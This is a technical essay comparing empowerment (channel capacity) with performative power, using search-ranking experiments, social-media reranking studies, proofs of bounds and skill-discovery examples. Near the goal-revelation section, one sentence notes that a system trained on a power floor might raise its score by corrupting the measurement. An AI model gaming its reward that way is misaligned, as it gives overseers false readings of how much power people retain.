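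Powermeter has the same limitation. Websites had no reason to respond to changes that only 85 people saw. If Google really demoted a shop, the shop might buy advertisements and win back some visitors, or it might lose so much income that its website gets worse and attracts even fewer.

A much larger experiment on social media also faced this problem. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to alter what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025, which included the US presidential election. They analysed 9,386 participants, each randomly assigned to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives. One alternative moved up posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and another did the same but also moved down insults and outrage. Two replaced political posts, one with posts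 that challenged stereotypes of Republicans and Democrats and the other with posts likely to interest both. The fifth added news from a politically varied list of reliable sources.

The main outcome was affective polarisation, the difference between how people feel about their own party and how they feel about the other. Taken together, the alternatives reduced an index of it by 0.027 standard deviations. On a scale from 0 to 100, the gap between people's warmth towards the two parties shrank by about 1.5 points, roughly as much as it has grown every two and a half years in recent decades. Adding news had the largest effect on the index (0.044 standard deviations), followed by moving outrage down (0.042).

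These effects are small, and the evidence for them is moderate. The combined effect was significant at the 5% level, but it was one of ten main outcomes. If there were no real effects and the ten tests were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be 40%. A fluke is less likely given an earlier experiment by Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*. They varied how much hostile political content 1,256 users of X saw over ten days and found a change of about 2.1 points on the same kind of scale.

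Stray and colleagues also measured how long people spent on each platform. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. The three changes sum to a fall of only 0.25 minutes, which understates how much the new rankings changed people's habits.

The extension worked only on desktop computers, although most people use social media mainly on their phones. It also couldn't show how politicians and journalists would behave if a platform rewarded constructive posts for everyone. Stray and colleagues expect that both limitations made the measured effect smaller than it would be in a full deployment. They also tested only rankings they hoped would do some good. The platforms' performative power over polarisation also depends on rankings that would increase polarisation, and one of those might have a much larger effect.

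## Both measures applied to the same search page

The Powermeter experiment produced the data needed to calculate both measures for one page. The channel's input is the arrangement of the page, which can be Google's original order, a swap that demotes the first result by one place, or a swap that demotes it by two. The output is whether a click goes to the result that Google originally ranked first. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that 43% of clicks went to that result in the original order and 24% after the one-place demotion. They reported a 27-point drop for the two-place demotion, which implies a rate of 16%. They did not calculate capacities, so all the figures in bits below are new calculations from their rates. The extension recorded only clicks, so a "search" here means one that ended in a click.

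The 27-point drop gives a lower bound of 0.27 on Google's performative power. If the one-place demotion were the only alternative to the original order, the bound would be 0.19.

### The capacity of one search

The per-person channel runs from the arrangement to the outcome of one randomly drawn search. Its mutual information is the entropy of the overall click rate minus the average entropy under each arrangement. If Google uses all three arrangements equally often, the overall click rate is 27.7%, which has an entropy of 0.851 bits. The average entropy under each arrangement is 0.805 bits, so the mutual information is 0.046 bits.

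Google can increase the mutual information by never using the one-place demotion. If it uses the other two arrangements half the time each, the overall click rate is 29.5%, and the mutual information is 0.875 − 0.810 = 0.065 bits. The one-place demotion doesn't help because its click rate lies between the other two. Someone who sees only whether the click went to the first result can't distinguish it from a random choice between the original order, with 30% probability, and the two-place demotion, with 70% probability. Both give a click rate of 24%, so using the one-place demotion only adds noise.

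The best weights are slightly uneven, although they change the result only in the fourth decimal place.

| Arrangement | Click rate | Entropy (bits) | Best weight | Divergence from the overall mix (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 0.43 | 0.986 | 0.476 | 0.065 |
| One-place demotion | 0.24 | 0.795 | 0 | 0.009 |
| Two-place demotion | 0.16 | 0.634 | 0.524 | 0.065 |

The last column shows that no other weights would give more mutual information. As with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, the largest divergence is an upper limit on the capacity. Here it equals the mutual information, so the per-person capacity is 0.065 bits. With only the original order and the one-place demotion, the same steps give 0.030 bits.

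These numbers are small, although the effect is large. Moving 27 clicks in a hundred could ruin a shop, but a search engine that used its page arrangements to send messages would need about 15 searches to send each yes-or-no answer. Suppose an observer knows that Google tossed a fair coin to choose between the original order and the two-place demotion. She does best by guessing the original order if the click went to the first result and the demotion otherwise. She will be right 63.5% of the time, compared with 50% if she sees nothing. Near even odds, though, a moderate change in probability removes very little uncertainty. A coin that lands heads 63.5% of the time still has an entropy of 0.95 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin.

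The same fact explains why the two measures grow at different rates. Going from the one-place to the two-place demotion raises the bound on performative power by 42%, from 0.19 to 0.27, while the capacity more than doubles.

The published rates are rounded to whole percentage points, which could change the calculated capacity by 0.002 or 0.003 bits. Sampling error has a larger effect. If the seven arrangements were equally common and the clicks independent, the margin of error on the 27 points would be about 1.5 points, or roughly 0.007 bits of capacity.

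The capacity also depends on what the observer knows about the search. Suppose half of all searches never lead to a click on the first result, wherever it is placed, and the other half lead to one 86% of the time in the original order and 32% after the two-place demotion. The averages are still 43% and 16%. The capacity is 0.065 bits for an observer who can't tell the two kinds of search apart. For an observer who can, it is 0.233 bits for the responsive kind and zero for the other, an average of 0.116. As with contextual empowerment, the extra knowledge can only raise the average. The bound on performative power is still 27 points, the average of 54 and zero.

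### One arrangement for everyone, or a new one for each search

A search engine handles many searches. If it applies one arrangement to all of them, the relevant channel is the population channel, whose output is the full record of everyone's clicks. If it picks an arrangement separately for each search, it has many more combinations to choose from. The table gives the capacity in both cases, assuming that each search leads to clicks independently of the others, at the rates above.

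| Searches | Capacity with one arrangement for all (bits) | Capacity with a separate choice for each (bits) | Bound on performative power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.065 | 0.065 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| 100 | about 1.2 | 6.5 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 1.58 | 65 | 0.27 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.58 | 65,000 | 0.27 |

With one arrangement for all, the capacity approaches log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, the most that a choice among three options can convey. After 100 searches, an observer would expect about 43, 24 or 16 clicks on the first result, depending on the arrangement, give or take four or five. She would rarely mistake the original order for a demotion, but she would often confuse the two demotions with each other. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) explains that Chernoff information determines how quickly such errors become rarer as searches accumulate. For click rates of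 24% and 16%, the chance of an error eventually halves with roughly every 137 further searches.

The middle arrangement is useless for a single search, because the only outcomes are a click or no click, and two outcomes cannot distinguish three arrangements. It becomes valuable in a large population, where the total number of clicks can take many values.

Population capacity is a poor measure of the size of an effect. The click rates of the two advertising slots that Narayanan and Kalyanam studied differ by only 0.0048, and the per-person capacity is about 0.00017 bits. After 50,000 searches, however, an observer could almost certainly tell from the record which slot an advertisement had occupied, and the population capacity would be above 0.99 bits, nearly the maximum for two options. A change that affects about one search in 200 would then score about the same as a change that affects every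 search.

For a platform with many users, this capacity depends mostly on how many options have distinguishable effects, much as empowerment on a grid without randomness depends on how many cells the agent can reach. Ten search results can appear in 3,628,800 orders. If each order produced a distinguishable record of clicks, the population capacity would be 21.8 bits, whether the differences were large or tiny.

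When Google chooses separately for each search, the capacities of the individual searches add up, so a million searches give about 65,000 bits. Recovering those bits requires a record that matches each click to its search. In *Coding Theorems for Noisy Permutation Channels*, Makur (2020) studied noisy channels whose outputs arrive in random order, so that only the totals carry information. The number of bits then grows only with the logarithm of the number of outputs. An observer who saw just the total number of clicks on first results could recover about 7 bits from a million searches, because chance variation makes nearby totals hard to tell apart.

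The lower bound on performative power is 0.27 throughout because it is an average per search. Performative power could be higher if Google can choose the arrangement separately for each search. Some people might respond more to the one-place demotion than to the two-place demotion, and Google could then pick whichever would change each person's behaviour more. The two click rates are too coarse to show this, so the bound stays at 0.27.

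An average has its own weakness, because a search engine with a hundred users can get the same score as one with a billion. Multiplying by the number of searches fixes this. At 0.27 per search, Google could redirect at least 270,000 clicks in a million searches. Capacity also grows in proportion to the number of searches when there is a separate choice for each search, but the population capacity for a single shared choice does not.

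Google's actions and sensor determine which of these capacities is its empowerment. Its sensor is the full log of its users' clicks. If it must choose one of three fixed arrangements for everyone, its empowerment is at most 1.58 bits. If it can personalise every page, its empowerment grows with its traffic. The per-person capacity is the empowerment of an agent that sees the result of only one search, but it is the fairest figure to compare with performative power because both describe the effect on a typical search.

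### Bounds that connect the two measures

For two actions, the total variation distance d between their outcome distributions sets limits on the per-person capacity C in bits:

d²/(2 ln 2) ≤ C ≤ d.

For a yes-or-no outcome, d is simply the difference between the two rates.

The lower limit comes from Pinsker's inequality, which relates total variation distance to relative entropy, another name for the Kullback-Leibler divergence. In the form given by *Strongly Convex Divergences* (2020), the relative entropy in bits between two distributions is at least 2/ln 2 times the square of the distance between them. Suppose each action has a probability of one half. The overall mix lies exactly midway between the two outcome distributions, at a distance of d/2 from each. The divergence of each from the mix is therefore at least

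(2/ln 2) × (d/2)² = d²/(2 ln 2).

The mutual information for equal weights is the average of the two divergences, so it is also at least d²/(2 ln 2). The capacity is the maximum mutual information over all weights, so it can't be lower.

The upper limit comes from comparison with an erasure channel, which either delivers its input intact or replaces it with a blank. Out of 100 searches, 43 lead to a click on the first result in the original order and 16 do after the two-place demotion. These rates would occur if 16 searches always led to the click, 57 never did, and 27 did only in the original order. Suppose the observer knows which searches depend on the arrangement. She learns the arrangement with certainty from those 27 and nothing from the other 73, so the capacity is 0.27 bits. The real observer sees the same clicks but doesn't know which searches depend on the arrangement. Having less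 information can't raise the capacity, so the real capacity is at most 0.27 bits.

Real people need not divide into these groups. The capacity depends only on the click rates, so the proof can use any division that reproduces them. Makur and Singh (2023) describe the general version in *Doeblin Coefficients and Related Measures*. The share of outcomes that do not depend on the input is called the Doeblin coefficient, and for two distributions it equals 1 − d.

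Powermeter's rates fit between the limits for every pair of arrangements.

| Arrangements compared | Lower limit (bits) | Capacity (bits) | Upper limit (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order and one-place demotion | 0.026 | 0.030 | 0.19 |
| Original order and two-place demotion | 0.053 | 0.065 | 0.27 |
| One-place and two-place demotions | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.08 |

All three capacities are close to the lower limit. *DISCO* (2025), a paper about evaluating machine-learning models on fewer examples, describes limits of the same shape for the mutual information with equal weights, where the lower limit is quadratic and the upper limit is linear.

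A shift of 27 points can correspond to very different amounts of information. If the click rates were 63.5% and 36.5%, the capacity would be 0.053 bits, almost exactly the lower limit. If they were 27% and zero, it would be 0.157 bits, because a single click would reveal which arrangement the person saw. The capacity would reach the upper limit of 0.27 bits if 27% of people clicked link A under one arrangement and link B under the other, while everyone else left the page under both. Every click would then identify the arrangement, and leaving would give no information about it. The total variation distance is 0.27 in all three cases, so it can't be converted into bits without knowing the outcome probabilities.

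To measure performative power, let the distance between a person's two potential outcomes be 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Makur and Singh recall that paired draws from two distributions agree with probability at most 1 − d, however the draws are paired. The outcomes must therefore differ for at least a share d of people. For example, if the click rate falls from 43% to 16%, the outcome must change in at least 27 of every 100 searches. With this distance, performative power is at least d for every action in the set.

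If the only two actions are the status quo and one alternative, the inequalities combine to give C ≤ d ≤ P, where P is performative power. The capacity in bits therefore can't exceed performative power. Here the capacity is 0.065 bits and performative power is 0.27.

This comparison can fail when there are more actions. Suppose a shop can recommend one of 64 products, and a tenth of its visitors click whatever it recommends while the rest leave. Changing the recommendation changes the outcome for a tenth of visitors, so performative power is 0.1. But each click identifies one product out of 64, which is 6 bits, so the per-person capacity is 0.6 bits. Going from two products to 64 doesn't raise performative power, because the largest change the shop can cause stays the same.

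With any number of actions, if performative power is zero, the per-person capacity is still zero, because no action changes anyone's outcome and so every action has the same outcome distribution. But capacity can be zero when performative power is not, because individual changes can cancel out in the totals.

### Radius and reach

Both measures have a geometric meaning if we treat outcome distributions as points in a space. A single number describes each distribution for the search page, so the space is a line from 0 to 1, with points at 0.43, 0.24 and 0.16. The bound on performative power is the greatest distance from the present arrangement to another point, here from 0.43 to 0.16.

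Capacity is the radius of the whole set of points around its best centre:

C = min over q of max over a of D(Pₐ‖q).

Pₐ is the outcome distribution under action a, and D is the relative entropy between it and a candidate centre q. The best centre minimises the largest divergence over all actions, and this minimum is the capacity. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* credits Csiszár with interpreting the capacity as a radius and proves that the actions with positive weight are all equally far from the centre. On the search page, the centre is a click rate of 28.9%. The original order and the two-place demotion are both 0.065 bits from it, while the one-place demotion is only 0.009 bits away.

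The centre is slightly below the midpoint of 29.5%. From the midpoint, the two-place demotion would be 0.071 bits away and the original order 0.059, because relative entropy changes faster near the ends of the line. Moving the centre slightly towards 16% makes the two distances equal.

Schneider and colleagues use this picture for an agent's ordinary actions, with the average distribution of its next state at the centre. Ji and colleagues extend it to whole policies that react to what happens along the way, and prove that an agent's empowerment is the radius of the set of future-state distributions it can reach from its present position. In one of their grid worlds, an agent needs a key to enter part of the map. An agent that sought the largest radius first picked up the key and then moved to the middle of the map, where it had a larger set of possible futures than it would have had there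 without the key.

Ji and colleagues also prove that empowerment measures how much sooner an agent can expect a given outcome if it commits to one course of action. On the search page, someone waiting for a click on the first result would wait 3.5 searches on average if Google mixed its arrangements in the best proportions, but only 2.3 if it kept to the original order. Someone waiting for a click elsewhere would wait longer, 1.75 searches instead of 1.41. Taking the base-2 logarithm of each ratio of waiting times (positive when the wait gets shorter), and weighting the two by how often each outcome occurs in the original order, gives

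0.43 × 0.575 − 0.57 × 0.320 = 0.065 bits.

The same calculation for the two-place demotion gives 0.065 bits again.

Capacity is a radius, so it doesn't depend on which click rate is the present one. Suppose Google had already adopted the one-place demotion, so that the present click rate was 24%. The largest change it could then make would be to raise the rate back to 43%, and the bound on performative power would be 0.19 instead of 0.27. The capacity would still be 0.065 bits, because the three possible click rates would be the same.

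This difference alone accounts for at most a factor of two. Measured in total variation distance as well, the radius would be 0.135, half the distance between the outer points. The longest step from the status quo is at least the radius, because the status quo is a possible centre and the radius is the longest step from the best centre. It is at most twice the radius, because any point can be reached from any other through the centre in two steps, each no longer than the radius.

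Larger disagreements arise because the two measures treat distance differently. Relative entropy depends on how much two distributions overlap, not on how far apart the outcomes are. Ji and colleagues prove that an agent in a continuous world can have any number of distinguishable courses of action whose results all lie within an arbitrarily small region. Empowerment can then grow without limit while performative power, measured by the distance between results, shrinks towards zero.

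## Potential influence and influence in use

Empowerment and performative power both measure potential influence, although researchers usually calculate empowerment from a model of what an agent could do and estimate performative power from what people did in an experiment. Like empowerment, performative power is defined as a maximum, in this case over everything in a firm's action set, including actions the firm will never take. The 27-point drop in the Powermeter data followed a demotion that the researchers carried out in people's browsers, so it is evidence of what Google could do to a search result.

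Hardt and Mendler-Dünner allow an investigator to use the measure either to ask whether a platform can cause a particular change or to assess the effect of something it has done. In the second case, the action set contains only the firm's actual conduct, so taking the maximum makes no difference. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues took this second approach when they studied the Google Shopping case, although they had to test milder changes in place of the disputed update.

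Empowerment also has a version without the maximum, called effective empowerment, which is the mutual information under the agent's own policy. Song and colleagues estimated it for language model agents. An agent that always takes the same action in a given state has an effective empowerment of zero, however many other actions it could have taken.

### Four numbers for one search page

Suppose Google keeps its original order for the first 90% of a year's searches, then moves the first result down one place for the remaining 10%. It could also move that result down two places but never does. The published click rates of 43%, 24% and 16% then give a value for each of the four quantities. The figures in bits are new calculations, which assume that Google's sensor records only the outcome of a single search.

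| | In bits | In distance |
|---|---|---|
| Maximised over the available actions | Empowerment: 0.065 | Performative power: at least 0.27 |
| As used | Effective empowerment: 0.010 | Effect of the observed conduct: at least 0.19 |

The top row describes potential influence and the bottom row describes influence in use, whether influence is measured in bits or as a distance. The difference between potential and use is therefore separate from the difference between bits and distance. Neither figure in the bottom row can exceed the one above it, provided that the action set includes what the firm did.

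The two figures in the bottom row also depend differently on when the demotion starts and how long it lasts. If it had started halfway through the year, effective empowerment would have been 0.030 bits. If Google kept the demotion throughout the following year, effective empowerment for that year would be zero, because an order that never varies conveys no information. Compared with the original order, the demotion would still have an effect of at least 0.19 in every search. Effective empowerment measures how much outcomes vary with the firm's choices, while the effect of a conduct measures how far outcomes are from what they would otherwise have been.

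### A ranking that never changes

Suppose a search engine has always shown the same two results in the same order, and 43% of people click the top one. The mutual information between order and click in its logs is zero because the order never changed, whether or not order affects clicks. Swapping the links might cut the original top link's share to 24%, as on Google, or people might already know which link they want and click it in either position.

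| | Order matters | Order doesn't matter |
|---|---|---|
| Click rate in the logs | 43% | 43% |
| Mutual information in the logs | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Click rate after a swap | 24% | 43% |
| Capacity | 0.030 bits | 0 bits |
| Performative power | at least 0.19 | 0 |

More searches wouldn't distinguish the two cases, which differ only in what happens after a swap. Statisticians call such an effect unidentifiable, meaning that more than one value would fit the data perfectly, however much data there was. Concluding from the zero in the logs that the engine had no influence could therefore be badly wrong.

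Most real platforms run one algorithm that shows different pages to different people, so the mutual information between page and click in their logs may be large. But if the algorithm has no random element, two people with identical data always get the same page, so the mutual information among such people is again zero. The association in the full logs might exist only because people with different data want different things.

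*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* proves that, without further assumptions, one can't separate the effect of a deterministic prediction from the effect of the data used to compute it. For example, suppose a video platform gives each viewer a score equal to twice her interest in a topic, x, and she then watches 5x minutes of videos about it. Her interest might account for all 5x minutes, in which case changing the score would do nothing. But every viewer's watch time would be the same if her interest directly accounted for only x minutes and each point of the score added two more.

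### Variation that helps

The simplest remedy is to choose some actions at random, as the Powermeter experiment did. If a search engine demoted its first result by two places in a random 1% of a million searches, the mutual information in its logs would be only 0.0024 bits per search. But the 10,000 demoted searches would be enough to estimate the 27-point drop in the click rate to within about 0.7 points. One could then calculate the capacity of 0.065 bits from the two click rates.

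Without randomness, an investigator has to rely on assumptions about how people respond. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* describes one way to exploit a complicated model. Suppose the video platform's score were 2x + x² instead of 2x. If interest directly adds a minutes per unit and each point of the score adds b minutes, a viewer watches

ax + b(2x + x²) = (a + 2b)x + bx²

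minutes. The curvature in the data now reveals b. This works only if the direct effect of interest is a straight line, since otherwise the curve might come from the viewers themselves.

A threshold can also help, much as nearly equal scores did in the study of search advertisements. If a platform puts videos on its front page when they score at least 0.8, comparing videos that score 0.79 with those that score 0.81 gives an estimate of how much viewing the placement adds. Applying that estimate to a video that scores 0.3 also requires assuming that placement adds the same amount of viewing for every video.

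Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, use events outside the platform. They model viewing and recommendations as a sequence in which each affects the other:

xₜ = f(xₜ₋₁) + g(uₜ₋₁) + ξₜ

uₜ = h(xₜ) + r(uₜ₋₁).

Here xₜ is what a person watches in week t, uₜ is what the platform recommends, and ξₜ is the influence of outside events, such as a jump in Bitcoin's price that makes people watch cryptocurrency videos. The functions f, g, h and r describe how each week depends on the one before. The aim is to learn g, the effect of recommendations on viewing, even though the platform's response contains no randomness.

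Suppose the platform recommends two cryptocurrency videos for each hour a viewer watched this week, plus half the number it recommended last week. Two viewers each watched four hours this week. One had 20 recommendations last week, after watching a lot when the price jumped, and the other had four. The platform will now recommend 18 videos to the first viewer and 10 to the second. If the first viewer watches an hour more than the second next week, one can attribute the extra hour to the eight extra recommendations.

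Cheng and colleagues prove that this approach generally requires outside shocks in two successive weeks. The earlier shock gives viewers different histories of recommendations, and the later one makes it possible for viewers with different histories to watch the same amount. The platform must also respond to changes in viewing. If its ranking never changes, no number of outside shocks would reveal the ranking's effect.

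The comparison also assumes that earlier weeks matter only through this week's viewing and recommendations. If the first viewer has a more lasting interest in cryptocurrency, the comparison will exaggerate the platform's influence. Comparing only viewers with similar long histories would reduce this problem, but matches quickly become scarce as the histories get longer. Cheng and colleagues show this with data on avocado sales in the United States, where price corresponds to the platform's action. They divided both prices and sales into high and low. When they accounted for one earlier period of sales, every sales history occurred with both high and low prices. When they accounted for nine, about 26% of the data had a sales history that never occurred with a high price.

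Estimates of an effect can be misleading when they rely on variation in users' own choices. *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* (2021) compares such estimates with randomised experiments on the same population. The study used four methods, including matching similar users and adjusting for their characteristics. All performed poorly, and in every case but one the estimated effect had the wrong sign. Users who choose a feature presumably differ from those who don't in ways the available data don't capture.

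### Actual and potential difference-makers

The philosopher C. Kenneth Waters drew a related distinction between actual and potential difference-makers in *Causes That Make a Difference* (2007). An actual difference-maker varies within a population and accounts for some of the variation in outcomes, while a potential one would change outcomes if it varied. On the search page that never changes, the order of the links can only be a potential difference-maker, but people's interests are an actual one because they help explain why some people click the first link and others don't.

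Paul Griffiths and colleagues connected this distinction to information theory in *Measuring Causal Specificity* (2015). They measured a cause's influence by the mutual information between interventions on the cause and its effect. This measures actual difference-making if the probabilities of the interventions are taken from the actual population, and can measure potential difference-making if other probabilities are used. Effective empowerment and empowerment differ in much the same way, except that empowerment always uses the probabilities that give the largest result.

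A platform shouldn't be excused because its ranking is only a potential difference-maker. If every user sees a rival's link in second place, the ranking can't explain why one user clicks it and another doesn't, but it may explain why so few users click it. Competition authorities care about this kind of effect, and measuring it requires a comparison with a different ranking.

### From capacity to a person's goals

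Neither empowerment nor effective empowerment takes account of what an agent wants. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, connect them to goals. They study the power of one human who shares an environment with a robot, and their results don't measure a platform's power over a population. They prove that

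attainment floor ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment.

All four quantities are in bits:

- Empowerment here is the version with feedback, calculated for the human while the robot's behaviour stays fixed.
- The directed information runs from her actions to the full sequence of states, given the way she does act across all the goals she might have.
- Goal revelation is the mutual information between her goal and the sequence of states. It measures how much an observer who doesn't know her goal would learn about it by watching.
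- The attainment floor depends on how likely she would be to attain each goal if she pursued it.

Empowerment can't be smaller than the directed information because it is a maximum over possible behaviours, including her own. Goal revelation can't exceed the directed information because her goal affects the world only through her actions. The floor on goal revelation holds because an observer can guess her goal from the one she attains. If she usually succeeds, this guess is usually right, so the sequence of states must reveal a good deal about her goal.

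In the simplest version of the theorem, she has N equally likely goals, no outcome satisfies more than one of them, and her average chance of failure is e. The floor is then

log₂ N − H(e) − e log₂(N − 1),

where H(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. If she fails at least as often as someone who picks a goal at random would guess wrongly, the floor is zero.

Suppose a machine has one button for coffee and one for tea. Each button delivers the right drink 90% of the time, and otherwise the machine jams. A person who is equally likely to want either drink has an attainment floor of 0.53 bits. The other three quantities are 0.9 bits, because a drink identifies her goal and a jam gives no information about it. If an engineer swaps the wires and she keeps pressing the same button for each drink, she will never get the one she wants. The floor falls to zero, but goal revelation remains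 0.9 bits, because an observer who knows about the swap can still infer her goal from the drink. This resembles the lamp with reversed wiring, except that the fault shows up in a measure based on attainment.

If this person only ever wanted coffee, she would always press the same button. The directed information in her behaviour would be zero, although the machine would serve her just as well. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that when people act predictably, all the information their actions generate comes from the variety of their goals. Song and colleagues supplied similar variety by setting their agents random goals in text games. If a platform has a single fixed aim and a single fixed ranking, its effective empowerment is zero because neither varies.

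Capacity can also be large when the other quantities are zero, such as when a person controls many switches unrelated to her goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each to compare the measures in less contrived cases. In every state, the human had eight actions and five possible outcomes, each of which was also a possible goal. She took a single action, the one most likely to achieve her goal.

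| Quantity | Average over 50,000 states (bits) |
|---|---|
| Empowerment | 0.585 |
| Directed information | 0.497 |
| Goal revelation | 0.497 |
| Attainment floor | 0.274 |

The inequalities held in every state. Directed information equalled goal revelation because the human never acted at random. Of the 50 states, the same one scored highest on both empowerment and goal revelation in 57.8% of environments. Two unrelated scores would share a top state only 2% of the time, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues understate the match when they compare it to a coin flip. Even when the top states differed, they were usually close. On average, the state with the highest goal revelation ranked at the 98th percentile for empowerment. The same state scored highest on goal revelation and the attainment floor less often, in 41.8% of environments.

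The simulation's design favoured agreement. Every outcome was something the human might want, so no useless options inflated her empowerment, and no actions had swapped effects. Agreement also fell as the researchers added actions and outcomes. The results are therefore weak evidence that a robot could help someone by maximising her empowerment in a much richer world.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also derive a floor on goal revelation that an investigator can estimate from the logs of a deployed system. It compares how often people attain the goal they are pursuing with how often they would satisfy a randomly chosen goal by accident. Suppose users have ten equally likely goals, attain the one they want in 80% of sessions, and satisfy two of the ten in an average session. The chance of satisfying a random goal is 20%, and the floor is

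0.8 log₂(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.8) = 1.2 bits.

The logs must include what each user wanted, which clicks alone rarely reveal. The floor is unsuitable as a training reward because the system might learn to raise its score by corrupting the measurement. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest using the floor to monitor how much power people retain as they come to rely on AI systems. It wouldn't measure the system's power over them, since a search engine that gives people what they want in 80% of sessions may still be able to redirect many of their clicks.

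## Cases in which the two measures disagree

Empowerment and performative power can rank two platforms in opposite orders. A platform with a thousand barely different options can have higher empowerment, measured in bits, than one with a single option that changes everyone's behaviour, even though the second platform has far more performative power. Except for results credited to named authors, the figures in these cases are new calculations from the published definitions.

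*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) starts from the set of futures an agent can bring about, where a future is defined by how much time the world spends in each state and what the agent does there. If one agent's set contains another's, the first agent scores at least as high on every measure that never falls when the set grows. Oberman counts empowerment among these measures, along with the largest deviation from a default course, which is close to performative power. The two measures can therefore rank two agents in opposite orders only if each agent can bring about a future the other can't, or if the agents start from different defaults. Even when the rankings agree, the measures can differ greatly on how far apart the two agents are.

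### Many trivial effects

Suppose a news site has 1,024 page designs that differ only in line spacing. The share of a five-minute visit that readers spend on the lead story is 0.5 under the first design and 0.501 under the last, a difference of 0.3 seconds. The shares under the other designs are evenly spaced between these two. If readers always respond to a given design in the same way, and the log records times to a tenth of a millisecond, each design produces a different recorded time. The capacity is then log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits, but the site's performative power over the share of reading time is at most 0.001.

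A second site has only two designs. One draws every reader's full attention to the lead story, and the other draws it all elsewhere. This site has a capacity of 1 bit and a performative power of 1.

Real readers are less consistent than this, but robotics researchers have encountered the same problem. In skill discovery, a robot learns to behave differently for each code it receives, so that an observer can infer the code from its behavior. Many methods reward the mutual information between the code and the robot's states. *Language Guided Skill Discovery* (2024) explains that the resulting skills often differ only slightly, because neural networks easily detect small numerical differences. A twitch of one finger earns the same reward as crossing the room if it identifies the code just as well. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) notes that mutual information stays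 the same under any reversible transformation of the states. Increasing the news site's range from 0.001 to 1 would therefore leave its capacity at 10 bits.

A coarser sensor helps. If the log rounds each share to the nearest hundredth, all 1,024 designs read as 0.50 and the first site's capacity is zero, while the second site keeps its 1 bit. But rounding can fail near a boundary. If the designs ran from 0.5045 to 0.5055, half would read as 0.50 and half as 0.51, and the first site would also score 1 bit.

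Adding noise to the sensor avoids this problem. With a Gaussian error whose standard deviation is 0.01, the first site's capacity falls to about 0.002 bits wherever its range lies, and the second site's stays at 1 bit. Salge and colleagues describe a similar benefit when an agent must choose a few action sequences to represent all its options. A little noise leads it to choose sequences that end far apart, because their outcomes overlap less.

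This repair works here, but someone has to choose how large a difference must be to matter, and empowerment has no notion of distance to guide that choice.

The other repair builds a distance into the formula. Mutual information is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the joint distribution of two variables and the distribution they would have if they were independent. Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, replaced the divergence with the Wasserstein distance:

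I_W(X;Y) = W(p(x,y), p(x)p(y)).

They argue that the divergence can be large even when the underlying data hardly differ, whereas a large Wasserstein distance means the data are far apart.

For the two sites, let X be the design and Y the lead story's share of reading time. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that data points must move to turn one distribution into the other. Each data point is a design paired with a share, and we let it move to another share but not to another design. If each design always produces the same share, I_W is the average distance between the shares produced by two designs drawn independently. Its largest value over all distributions over designs is 0.0005 for the first site and 0.5 for the second, so the ranking now matches that of performative power.

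However, the new measure barely reflects the number of options. Suppose a shop can send everyone to any item it chooses, and any two different items are a distance of 1 apart. With two, ten and a thousand items, the new measure is 0.5, 0.9 and 0.999, while the capacity is 1, 3.32 and 9.97 bits. The repair has replaced a measure of how many outcomes the shop can produce with one that mainly captures how far apart they are.

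Skill discovery has largely accepted that exchange in its newer methods. *METRA* (2023) derives Wasserstein counterparts of three earlier methods based on mutual information. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) gives a common working version, in which the robot's reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

(φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z.

Here z is the robot's code, treated as a direction, and φ places each state on a map. Training limits φ so that no step is longer on the map than its real length d(s, s′). The robot therefore earns the most reward by travelling far in the direction of its code.

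The result then depends on the choice of distance, d. *Language Guided Skill Discovery* notes that this choice governs what the robot learns. One method uses the straight-line distance between states, and another uses a learned distance that gives more credit for changes that are hard to bring about. Ozair and colleagues say that the distance should express prior beliefs about the task, independently of the data. An investigator measuring performative power faces the same choice, which is harder because a firm and its critics may disagree about which changes matter.

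### Disruption without control

Suppose everyone on a shopping site picks the first of ten items. The site could change its pages in many ways, but every change would lead people to pick an item at random, so nine in ten would choose a different one. If any change of item counts as a distance of 1, the site's performative power is 0.9.

The site's per-person capacity is 0.76 bits if it can also keep its present pages. A click on any item other than the first would prove that the site had changed its pages, while a click on the first item would leave some doubt.

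Compare a site that can send everyone to whichever item it chooses.

| Number of items | Power, random picks only | Power, any chosen item | Capacity, random picks only (bits) | Capacity, any chosen item (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.76 | 3.32 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999999 | 1 | almost 1 | 19.93 |

Both measures rank the second site higher, as Oberman's argument requires. A site that can send people to any item could also pick an item at random for each person, so it can do everything the first site can. But the two sites have almost equal performative power, and the difference shrinks as the number of items grows.

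Hardt and colleagues describe performative power as the ability to steer a population. Steering normally includes a choice of direction, so the word poorly describes what the first site can do. The site can decide whether to disrupt people's choices but not where they go. Its 0.76 bits of capacity come only from that decision. If we remove the option of keeping the present pages, its capacity drops to zero because all the remaining actions have the same effect, but its performative power is still 0.9.

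The site does have power. The seller of item 1 could lose 90% of her sales if the site changed its pages, and the site could demand money for leaving them alone. Oberman deliberately counts destructive capacity as power when assessing how much of a threat a system poses.

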